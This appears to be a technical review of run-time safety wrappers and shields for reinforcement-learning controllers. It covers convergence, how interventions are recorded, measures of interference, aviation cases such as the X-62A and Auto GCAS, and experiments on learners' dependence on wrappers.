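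The designer must also define the wrapper's coverage, meaning the operating conditions in which the monitor can detect a danger and a fallback controller can handle it. The designer then writes the resulting requirements into the aircraft's specification, and engineers check them by the usual methods. The standard therefore sets no failure rate or number of test flights of its own. It also aims to let manufacturers update the learner after certification with few changes to the approval. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of drones built on the same principle, with safety functions that run independently of the unproven autopilot.

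Learned controllers flew before the standard existed. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes test flights from 2006 to 2008 in which a neural network kept learning while pilots flew with simulated damage and faulty control surfaces. The project revealed unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. Verifying such controllers was a main goal of NASA's next programme, which began in 2009.

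In late 2022 the Air Force and the research agency DARPA installed machine-learning agents in the X-62A. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the programme made 21 test flights and went from installation to dogfights against crewed F-16s in less than a year. The base also reported that the aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team told ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, that they had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulations.

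The wrapper around the agents was an old and simple system called "safety trips". The Air Current reports that the jet's trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilize the aircraft and give control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but the school rated every flight as low risk, no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

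The number of flights cannot justify that rating. Twenty-one flights without a failure would give an upper bound of 13 percent on the failure rate, but only if they all tested the same system, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights. The safety trips provide better evidence because they stayed the same. They had protected the aircraft through two decades of other experiments, and they work independently of the experimental controller, so that record still applied when the controller was a neural network. But they rely on the handover to a pilot that Fisac and colleagues wanted to avoid, and a drone has no pilot on board.

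In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) planned a hypothetical flight test of a learned controller with a newer kind of wrapper. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a jet into formation with a crewed aircraft. A wrapper based on control barrier functions prevents collisions and keeps the jet inside its test area. The safety trips serve as a second wrapper, and a safety pilot backs up both. The lead aircraft can be simulated at first, so that a collision would harm nobody.

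Their analysis looks for failures that occur when every component works as designed. For each command, including the wrapper's own, the engineers ask what happens if it comes when it should not, fails to come when it should, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. For example, a turn away from the edge of the test area is dangerous if it is toward the lead aircraft. In an earlier test with a conventional controller, the automatic collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, while the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. Engineers can use this method to measure how often a wrapper would raise false alarms without giving it control, but not to check whether its recoveries work.

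Rules for the learner itself are still incomplete. EUROCAE's working group *WG-114* lists its planned aviation standard for machine learning as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The group's analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. EASA expects evidence including robustness tests and continued performance monitoring within a declared operational domain.

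## Can one wrapper serve any learning algorithm?

Independence from the learner means both that the machine stays safe whatever the learner proposes and that the learner can still learn its task while the wrapper changes some of its actions. The first can hold without the second. For example, a wrapper that kept a car parked forever would be safe with any learner, but no learner could learn to drive with it.

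Whatever action the learner proposes, the wrapper returns one that keeps the machine in the safe set, so a machine that starts there never leaves. This proof holds for any learner, from a trained network to a random number generator.

The proof requires every command to pass through the wrapper, both during and after training. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a learner's policy may still contain unsafe actions after training, even if the learner was punished each time it proposed one. The proof also fails for a wrapper like gatekeeper if the learner does not behave as the wrapper predicted.

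Learning needs further conditions, because a learning algorithm has to work out what its actions do, and the wrapper sometimes executes a different action.

### When does a wrapped learner still converge?

Most reinforcement learning theory concerns Markov decision processes, in which the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, and these probabilities stay the same over time. Some algorithms provably converge to the best policy in any such process. Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each state, does so if it keeps trying every action in every state.

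Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield and its environment together form another Markov decision process, in which each state pairs an environment state with a shield state. When the learner proposes an action, the shield passes or replaces it, and the environment responds. The learner treats the result as the effect of the action it proposed. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore converges on this one too.

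Krasowski and colleagues write out the new process for replacement. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, the learner now faces

T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if a is safe in s, and otherwise Σ_ã π_r(ã | s) T(s, ã, s′),

where π_r(ã | s) is the probability that the wrapper substitutes the safe action ã. The reward changes in the same way. Suppose the wrapper replaces a dangerous burst of acceleration with braking at either 3 or 5 m/s², each half the time. The learner then finds that "accelerate" slows the car by one of two amounts. This is strange but consistent, so the learner can work out how good it is.

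The argument has two conditions. One is that the learner may need to observe the shield's state. Suppose the water tank holds 50 litres and the learner proposes to close the valve. The shield lets the valve close if it opened a minute ago, but keeps it open to limit wear if it opened only a second ago. A learner that observes only the water level therefore gets different results from the same action at the same level, so it no longer faces a Markov decision process. It also needs to observe how long the valve has had its present setting. The car's learner needs no extra input, because the wrapper's decision depends only on distance and speed.

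Adding the shield's state to the learner's input can be awkward. Feng and colleagues found that, with their adaptive shields, the environment's state contains large objects that change in size, which are hard to feed to a neural network.

The other condition is that the substitution rule must not change over time. It may depend on the state and the learner's proposal, and it may be random, but the probabilities must be fixed. Wrappers that improve with data break this condition. When Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor updated its safe set in flight, a command blocked in one state could pass in the same state a few seconds later. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that changes continuously as new data arrive, so the argument does not cover it either. Feng and colleagues' shields stop changing once they have used up their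 safety budget, after which the condition holds again. *FAITH* (2026) trains its wrapper alongside the learner but keeps the wrapper fixed during each update of the learner's policy, so the learner faces a single process within each update, though the process still changes between updates.

The argument also carries over only the guarantees that an algorithm already has. Algorithms that use large neural networks, such as PPO, generally have no guarantee of finding the best policy even without a wrapper. Convergence also doesn't imply fast learning. Oh and colleagues' theorem goes further by comparing the final result with the best safe policy, but how quickly a particular learner adapts to a wrapper has to be measured by experiment.

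### What should the learner record after an intervention?

A learner improves from records of the form "in this state I took this action, received this reward and reached this state". After an intervention there are two candidates for the action. Suppose the car is 10.99 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s, the learner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², and the wrapper brakes at 5 m/s² instead. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step:

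- **The proposed action.** The record pairs "accelerate at 2" with the reward and next state that braking produced.
- **The proposed action with a penalty.** The record is the same, but with a lower reward.
- **The executed action.** The record pairs "brake at 5" with its true results.
- **Both.** The learner receives the penalized record and the record of the executed action.

Recording the executed action is accurate, but it can distort an on-policy learner's updates. PPO draws its actions at random from a distribution, usually a bell curve for continuous actions, and shifts the curve towards actions that did better than expected. An action a shifts the curve's centre μ in proportion to (a − μ)/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. If the curve is centred on 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², this factor is typically about 1 in either direction for the learner's own actions, but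 −7 for full braking at −5 m/s². The update also assumes that actions appear in the data as often as the current policy would choose them, and this policy would almost never choose full braking.

Recording the proposed action avoids the problem, because that action did come from the policy. *FAITH* trains PPO this way, using the probability of the proposed action and the rewards of the executed one. With projection, the executed actions pile up on the edge of the safe range, and their distribution generally has no usable formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier theoretical result that the probability of the proposed action still gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the policy.

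An off-policy learner can use a record of either the proposed action or the executed one. It estimates how good each action is, so the results of full braking are valid evidence about full braking even if the wrapper chose it. But if the learner records only executed actions, it gets no evidence about the proposals the wrapper refused and may keep making them. Feng and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, and stored the proposed action.

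Penalties help with a further problem, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. At 10.99 m and 10.2 m/s, projection turns proposals to accelerate at 2 m/s², coast, or brake at 1 m/s² into the same action, braking at about 2.1 m/s². All three lead to the same reward and next state, so the learner gets no information about which proposal was closest to being safe. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Here the squared distances are about 16.8, 4.4 and 1.2, so the penalty pushes the learner towards the safe range. However, the learner is then no longer maximizing the original reward alone.

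### Why masking needs access to the learner

Replacement and projection act on the command the learner outputs, so they work even without access to the learner's internals. Masking has to act earlier, while the learner is choosing an action.

Suppose a learner would accelerate with probability 0.6, coast with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.1, and only coasting and braking are safe. Masking sets the probability of accelerating to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.4, which gives 0.75 for coasting and 0.25 for braking. Masking therefore requires access to the probabilities inside the learner.

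Deep Q-networks (DQN), a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, need two changes. The learner must choose the best action from among the safe ones, and it must consider only safe actions when it estimates the value of the next state. Without the second change, it may value a state for an action that the mask will never permit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that supplies the mask at every step as a list of true and false values, but the learner must be able to accept that list. The experiments used both ordinary PPO and MaskablePPO, a variant that accepts a mask.

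Masking is harder still when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for this, so they proposed one that scales the learner's full range of actions down to the safe range. Their method requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. The car near the wall does not meet this requirement, because its safe actions all lie at the braking end. Masking also needs the whole set of safe actions, or at least a large part of it, whereas replacement needs only one safe action.

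Some versions of the other methods also need access to the learner. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield can use a ranking of actions, which a learner that outputs a single command does not provide. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* uses the learner's estimates to choose the best permitted action, which is easy with Q-learning but depends on how the learner works. Designers can also build projection into the learner's policy so that the learner can calculate how a change in its proposal would change the executed action, but the training software must then be able to differentiate the wrapper.

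Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable performance is the same whether projection is part of the policy or part of the environment. For one family of algorithms with random policies, the updates are also identical. For algorithms with deterministic policies, the updates differ, and action aliasing did more harm when projection was part of the policy, unless the designers added a remedy. Leaving the learner unchanged is therefore a reasonable default.

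### Three kinds of wrapper with five learners

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a quadrotor hovering. The quadrotor moved only in a vertical plane and had six state variables. All three wrappers used the same safe set, so differences in the results came from how they changed actions.

The five learners were the off-policy algorithms TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DQN, and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a fixed list of actions. Each combination had ten training runs with different random seeds. No wrapped learner ever broke a safety limit. Without a wrapper, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC still had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent on the quadrotor after training.

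The table gives average scores on the quadrotor after training, where scores closer to zero are better. Replacement here means a random safe action.

| Learner | Replacement: proposed action recorded | Replacement: proposed, with penalty | Replacement: executed action recorded | Projection: proposed action recorded | Projection: proposed, with penalty | Projection: executed action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
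| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Recording the executed action gave both versions of PPO their worst scores. PPO mostly failed to learn, so with replacement the wrapper chose the quadrotor's action on 86 percent of steps for continuous PPO and 82 percent for discrete PPO, compared with 23 and 2 percent when the proposed action was recorded. For the off-policy learners, which action was recorded made little difference, though with projection, recording the executed action worked slightly better than recording the proposed action without a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a penalty where possible, and recording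 the executed action only for off-policy learners.

Replacement did best on average, although its substitute action doesn't depend on what the learner proposed. One reason is that projection leaves the machine at the edge of the safe set. After the wrapper brakes the car at 2.1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car has no room to spare, and the only safe action at the next step is full braking. If the wrapper had braked fully for that tenth of a second, the car would still have 59 cm to spare, and the learner could then choose any braking rate from about 2 to 5 m/s². With projection, small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimization problem without a solution.

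Results varied between learners, which the average does not show. When proposals were recorded, masking scored −0.16 with TD3, better than either alternative, but −0.43 with continuous PPO, worse than both. An engineer who chose a wrapper based on results with one learner could easily choose badly for another.

The pendulum was too easy to show much difference between the combinations, and almost all of them scored close to zero. The clearest exception was again PPO with projection and the executed action recorded, which scored −1.14 for the continuous version.

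Both tasks also reward the learner for staying near a safe resting point. A wrapper that keeps a quadrotor close to hovering therefore does part of the learner's task, which probably helps explain why wrapped learners did so much better than most unwrapped ones. Car racing would be a harder test, because the best scores come from driving near the car's limits. Krasowski and colleagues say that two stabilization tasks are not enough to settle which approach is best.

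### Grid worlds, driving and a submarine

Alshiekh and colleagues tested more varied tasks, but they report learning curves and few numbers. In two grid worlds, a robot using Q-learning had to visit coloured regions in order. It also had to avoid hitting walls and, depending on the grid, avoid a moving opponent or avoid staying too long on a bomb. The shields took at most two seconds to compute. Shielded robots never broke a rule and tended to learn faster, partly because the learner could update its estimates for several actions after one intervention.

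In the larger grid, only one version found the best path. Its learner gave the shield a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for corrections. Versions with penalties settled on worse paths, although penalties usually helped on Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor. Perhaps the best path in the grid passes close to danger, so a learner that avoids corrections takes a detour. Penalties therefore need testing on each task.

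In the driving task, a DQN learner had to steer a car around a block without hitting a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. A DQN learner also played the Atari game Seaquest from screen images alone, with a shield that made its submarine surface before the oxygen ran out. The shield enforced its rules without changing the learner's performance. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues tried both Q-learning and SARSA, a related on-policy algorithm. Both reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

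### Testing independence by exchanging the learner

The most direct test of independence is to keep the wrapper fixed and change the learner, as the water tank experiment did on a small scale. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) ran a larger test in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, using DQN, double DQN, PPO, a discrete version of SAC and REINFORCE (an early policy-gradient algorithm). The learners worked in four kinds of grid world where they could see only part of their surroundings, such as a maze with hidden traps.

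Unshielded learners averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while shielded learners had none. After training, 95 percent of shielded runs succeeded, compared with 40 percent of unshielded ones. Carr and colleagues note that the shield can fail if its map of which moves are possible is wrong.

This is good evidence that safety does not depend on the learner, but weaker evidence about how well each algorithm learns. The success rates are averages, so they could hide one algorithm that learned badly, as PPO did on the quadrotor when it recorded executed actions. The shield also worked by masking, so each learner had to accept a mask.

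A test of safety alone does not need an agent that learns. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) tests each shield with three agents: one that pursues reward and ignores safety, one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that picks actions uniformly at random. The safety-trained agent helps identify shields that interfere too much, while the reward-seeking agent is more likely to expose a shield that allows unsafe behavior. To test learning as well, an experimenter would have to train several on-policy and off-policy algorithms behind the same wrapper and report each algorithm's score separately, along with the record it used after interventions.

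## How is interference defined and measured?

A wrapper can keep every learner safe and still interfere far more than it has to. How much it interferes depends partly on what one counts, because people who ask for "minimal" intervention have meant at least four things by it:

- refusing as few actions as possible
- changing a refused action as little as possible
- intervening at as few steps as possible
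- returning control as soon as possible

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields achieve the first. Hobbs and colleagues ask for the second, an executed action as close as possible to the proposed one. The review that compared three backup-based wrappers used the third, the share of steps left to the learner. Fisac and colleagues' requirement combines the first with the fourth.

The number of actions a wrapper would refuse in each state depends only on the wrapper, since an engineer can list them without knowing what controller is inside. The other three measures also depend on the learner. A cautious learner hardly ever triggers even a bad wrapper, so comparing two wrappers by how often they intervene is fair only if both surround the same controller.

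### Two wrappers, two rankings

Suppose two wrappers guard the same learner on the same task. One switches to a fallback controller, which changes the learner's action by 2 units at each of 5 steps. The other projects the learner's action, which changes it by 0.1 units at each of 40 steps.

| Measure | Switching wrapper | Projecting wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Steps changed | 5 | 40 |
| Total change | 10 | 4 |
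| Total of squared changes | 20 | 0.4 |
| Largest single change | 2 | 0.1 |

The switching wrapper intervenes less often, but the projecting wrapper changes the learner's commands less in total. Which measure matters more depends on the use. The X-62A's safety trips disconnect the experimental controller whenever they act, so the number of interventions matters most there. Even frequent changes of 0.1 would hardly affect a learner that already adds random noise of half a unit to its commands.

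Two wrappers can also reject the same actions but differ in how much they change them. At 10.99 m from the wall and 10.2 m/s, the car's wrapper rejects a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² whether it uses replacement or projection. Both versions are least restrictive, but projection changes the command by 4.1 m/s², while replacing it with full braking changes it by 7 m/s². When Alshiekh and colleagues' shield works by replacement, it substitutes an arbitrary safe action that the designer chose beforehand, which may be far from the proposed one. Their proof of minimal interference therefore covers which actions the shield rejects but not how much it changes them.

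### Acting early to change less

Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal wrapper as one that keeps the machine safe with the smallest total change over all time,

∫₀^∞ ‖u_executed(t) − u_learner(t)‖ dt.

No wrapper can minimize this total while the machine is running, because that would require knowing every action the learner will propose. The total can also be infinite. If the car has stopped at the wall and the learner keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s², the total grows by 2 every second forever. Practical wrappers therefore minimize only the change they are making now, or switch controllers at the edge of the safe set.

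Wabersich and colleagues approximated the ideal for their pendulum test by giving the optimizer the whole sequence of commands in advance. The wrapper overrode the commands for about the first 1.8 seconds, then passed the rest unchanged. This works because an upright pendulum magnifies small differences, so a well-chosen early push can bring it to a position from which the later torques happen to keep it upright.

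The wrappers that did not know the future deviated far more in total. Among them, a predictive filter that planned 20 steps (one second) ahead deviated least, and the same filter planning only two steps ahead deviated most. In general, the wrappers with the largest safe sets changed the commands least. But the differences among these wrappers were small compared with their distance from the ideal, and the test used only one sequence of commands, so their ranking might well change with another sequence.

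The experiment shows that two of the meanings of "minimal" can conflict. A least restrictive wrapper waits to intervene until the machine reaches the edge of the safe set. The ideal wrapper intervenes at once, because a short intervention now avoids a longer one later. An engineer who wants the smallest total change may therefore have to accept some interventions before safety requires them.

### What the proof for shields establishes

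Alshiekh and colleagues prove in three steps that every correct shield would have to block any action that their shield blocks.

1. The shield refuses an action only if it could lead out of the winning region. From outside that region, the environment can force a broken rule within finitely many steps, whatever the system does, and without departing from the abstraction.
2. Imagine an environment that chooses at random, at every step, among all the observations the abstraction allows. Every finite sequence of allowed observations then has a probability above zero, including those that break the rule.
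3. This imaginary environment is consistent with the abstraction and with everything the shield has observed so far, so the designer cannot rule it out. In this environment, allowing the action would create a chance of failure that no later choice could remove.

The shield refuses to open the valve when the water tank is at 94 litres. If the level rose by 0, 1 or 2 litres each second with equal probability, it would reach 100 litres before the valve was allowed to close only if it rose by 2 litres three times in a row. The probability of this is 1 in 27, which is enough for the proof.

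More actions may be safe in the real tank than in the shield's abstraction of it. If someone always draws at least half a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, but a shield whose abstraction omits this minimum outflow still blocks the action and counts as minimally interfering.

With a coarser model, the gap can be large. Suppose the designer knows only that an open valve lets in between 1 and 20 litres per second. The level could then rise by 60 litres before the valve is allowed to close, so the shield never lets the valve open above 39 litres. If the real inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second, the shield needlessly blocks the learner from opening the valve at every level from 40 to 93 litres, more than half the tank. The shield is least restrictive only relative to its model, just as a reachability wrapper is least restrictive only relative to its disturbance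 bound.

The proof also does not depend on how likely the failure is. The wrapper refuses an action with a one in a billion chance of failure just as it refuses one with a 1 in 27 chance, provided that no later action can remove that chance. A wrapper with a probabilistic guarantee could allow the first action and refuse the second.

### How to measure conservativeness

Engineers have to measure how conservative a wrapper is on the real machine, because a theorem about the model cannot establish this. They can measure the size of the safe set, the rate of unnecessary interventions, the amount of chattering and how much the wrapper reduces the reward.

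**Size of the safe set.** Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing wrappers by the volume of their safe sets, since a larger set gives the controller more states to operate in. The result depends heavily on which states are included. The wet-road wrapper requires v²/8 metres of distance, while a car on a dry road needs v²/10. Among all states with speeds up to 10 m/s and distances up to 20 m, the wrapper's safe set covers 95 percent of the true one. If the range of distances is extended to 100 m, the figure rises to 99 percent, though the wrapper brakes just as early. States far from the wall are safe under either assumption, so including more of them raises the percentage. Weighting each state by how often the learner would go there would be more informative.

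For most robots, nobody knows the true safe set, so in practice researchers can compare wrappers with each other instead. On the pendulum, the 20-step predictive filter had a larger safe set than even the reachability wrapper, whose set Wabersich and colleagues had trimmed slightly to allow for numerical error.

An intervention is unnecessary if the machine could still have stayed safe after the learner's action. A tester can check this in a simulator by returning to the moment of the intervention, executing the refused action and then switching to the best available fallback controller. If the machine stays safe, the intervention was unnecessary, at least under the simulated conditions. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because a better fallback controller might have kept it safe.

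If real danger is rare, most of a wrapper's interventions can be unnecessary even when it has few false alarms. Suppose a wrapper intervenes without cause once in 1,000 flights, and a crash would otherwise occur once in 50,000. For every crash it prevents, it takes control 50 times without cause, so 98 percent of its interventions are unnecessary. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the acceptable balance depends on the machine. A lift should tolerate many false alarms to avoid one missed detection, because doors that reopen for no reason are a minor annoyance, while doors that fail to detect a person are dangerous.

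A count of intervention steps is the same for one takeover lasting 50 steps as for 50 takeovers of one step each. The second is usually worse, because rapid switching, called chattering, can wear out motors and make passengers uncomfortable. Engineers should therefore also count how often control switches between the learner and the fallback controller. The usual remedy for chattering is to keep the fallback controller in charge for a minimum time, which was a hundredth of a second in the pendulum's switching wrapper. A longer minimum reduces chattering, but the learner gets control back later and may rarely be in charge.

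Engineers can measure interference as lost reward by comparing the wrapped controller's score with that of the best controller that stays safe. An unwrapped controller is a poor standard if it earns its score by taking risks. Counting interventions is not enough, because one badly timed intervention can ruin a task while hundreds of small ones may not affect it. The simulated drone stayed on average two and a half times as far from its goals when its wrapper assumed the strongest possible wind as when it measured how the wind was changing.

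### Auto GCAS and the human pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft is a case in which the designers ranked interference above the danger itself. It wraps a human pilot, not a learner. Hobbs and colleagues give its main requirements in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the first requirement, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. Under the second, it must not activate during landings, and the pilot can turn it off or select a mode with smaller safety buffers for flying low.

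The collision avoidance system puts preventing collisions last among its priorities for a practical reason. In a psychological study during the system's development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", an automatic recovery with no collision imminent, would probably make pilots switch the system off. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. If half the pilots flew with it switched off, that would fall to 49 percent, and a less capable system that everyone left on could save more lives. Avoiding interference is therefore part of keeping people safe when a wrapper can be switched off. A learner should not be able to switch off its wrapper, so designers of wrappers for learners cannot simply copy this order of priorities.

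The designers called a recovery nuisance-free if it started after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. To find that moment, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, the pilots rated its timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was.

The researchers measured the timing by the "time available", which is zero if a recovery begun at that moment would just scrape the ground. Based on the results, they set a limit so that a recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available.

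By the strict definition of least restrictive, any recovery that starts before the time available reaches zero is too early. The pilots' criterion is looser and allows designers up to 1.5 seconds of margin for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path. The car approaching the wall at 10 m/s has 1.5 seconds available when it is 25 m away, so by the same criterion its wrapper could brake at 25 m instead of 10 m. A human driver would probably have braked by then, but a learner may have no sense of discomfort and may be learning to brake at the last moment. The same margin would then block much of that learning.

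Auto GCAS is also minimal in only some of the four senses. It acts rarely and late, but it then replaces the pilot's command with its full recovery manoeuvre, including a 5 g pull, even when a smaller correction might have been enough. Pilots accepted this manoeuvre partly because it matched their training. A system with only one manoeuvre can have to intervene earlier than a system with several, because it cannot wait for a later escape by another route. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft consider three or more manoeuvres, and one popular approach is to wait until only one is still available.

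Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. When the head of the company's Israeli division announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system, she said it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company may not have updated its total, since the US Air Force had already counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved in 2022, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

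People can disagree even about whether the software saved an aircraft. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with all three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one as confirmed. The counts differ partly because Defense Department officials apparently reached different conclusions. Testers face the same difficulty in identifying unnecessary interventions, because both judgements depend on what would have happened without the wrapper.

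A count of saves is evidence that the system prevents crashes, but separate tests are needed to show that it leaves pilots alone when they are in no danger. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes how the US Navy tested a similar system for older F/A-18 Hornets, which takes over only if the pilot fails to respond to its warnings. The Navy used 16 of its 64 test flights, over flat desert and mountains, to check for false warnings and recoveries. The whole campaign produced only minor anomalies, and none required a design change. Sixteen flights are enough to expose a frequent nuisance but not a rare one. Even if none of them had a false recovery, the true rate could be as high as 17 percent of such flights (the 95 percent upper bound), and a single false recovery might be enough to make a pilot switch the system off.

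## Does a wrapper change what the learner ends up learning?

Unlike a fighter pilot, who already knows how to fly when a wrapper takes over, a learner is still working out what its actions do, so each intervention alters the evidence it learns from. Suppose the car's learner drives at the wall a thousand times and proposes to accelerate every time, but the wrapper always brakes and stops the car safely. In the learner's records, accelerating towards a wall leads to a gentle stop. The learner has no reason to do anything else, so the car will crash on the next run if someone removes the wrapper.

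The learner also collects no data about states the wrapper keeps it out of. It may learn slowly if the wrapper holds it in one place, as happened when Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor hovered just above the floor.

A learner depends on its wrapper if it needs the wrapper to act safely and complete its task. A simple test is to run the trained policy with and without the wrapper and compare the results.

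### 880 learners with and without a wrapper

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 learners in simulation, with ten random seeds for each of 88 setups. They used PPO and SAC on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. Some wrappers switched to a fallback controller and others projected the action. Each kind had one version that used a safe set defined in advance and another that simulated the fallback. After training, each policy attempted its task 100 times, both with and without the wrapper.

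In the docking task, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The wrapper enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The table gives the averages for PPO in two dimensions, with a wrapper that simulates the fallback controller and switches to it when necessary.

| How the learner trained | Success with wrapper | Success without wrapper | Steps over a speed limit without wrapper |
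|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 73% | 27% | 144 of 321 |
| No wrapper, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 1 of 697 |
| Wrapper | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
| Wrapper, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |

The learners in the third row clearly depended on the wrapper, because their success fell from 92 to 34 percent when it was removed. But learners trained without a wrapper did no better when tested without one. Neither group's training reward included the speed limit, and learners penalized for speeding docked safely on their own. So the wrapper probably did not harm these learners' training. It enforced a speed limit that the reward left out and the learners never learned.

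Small differences in the table mean little. The study's four batches of two-dimensional runs without a wrapper or penalty were apparently trained in the same way, yet their success rates range from 20 to 47 percent. Hamilton and colleagues also found that whether a learner became dependent varied with the random seed.

A penalty for interventions sometimes prevented dependence on the wrapper. In three dimensions, with the same kind of wrapper, penalized learners succeeded in 89 percent of runs with the wrapper and 92 percent without it. They lost only 0.001 points per intervention, compared with at least 0.1 for each step over a speed limit. In two dimensions, penalized learners still triggered between 100 and 200 interventions per run with three of the four wrappers.

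Success rates can also understate how much a learner depends on its wrapper, because they can miss unsafe behaviour. PPO trained with a projecting wrapper and a penalty docked in 93 percent of runs with the wrapper and 80 percent without it, but it was speeding on 153 of 391 steps once the wrapper was removed. The best results came from the wrapper that used a predefined safe set and switched controllers. Learners trained with that wrapper and a penalty docked about equally often with and without it, and were speeding on only about one step in 560. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that switching at the last moment lets the learner gather more varied experience than projection does.

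On the pendulum, PPO succeeded in every run with or without the wrapper, unless it recorded the executed actions. Overall, PPO gained more from wrappers than SAC. The docking results are weak evidence about SAC, though, because it almost never docked in any setup and the designers chose the reward values with PPO in mind.

### Training with a predictive filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied wrappers that stay on after training. They trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, along a figure of eight. The path extended slightly beyond the permitted region, so following it exactly would break the limits.

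The experiment changed ordinary training in three ways. A predictive safety filter corrected the learner's actions, the learner received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and each run began from a state where the filter could find a valid plan. The table compares this modified training with ordinary training. The highest possible score is 250, and scores exclude the penalties.

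| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

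Each learner did best, or equally well, under the conditions it had trained in. Those trained without the filter scored lower when it was turned on, because it blocked parts of the path they had learned to fly. Those trained with the filter and a small penalty for corrections could barely fly without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed the difference in score between flying with and without the filter, but every policy still broke limits when the filter was off. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter, even for learners that were penalized for corrections during training.

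When both were run with the filter on, the best learner trained with it scored 2 percent more than the best one trained without it, much less than the variation between runs. The difference in smoothness was larger. After training with the filter and a penalty weight of 10, the motor commands changed at about a quarter of the rate seen after ordinary training without a penalty, so there was much less chattering.

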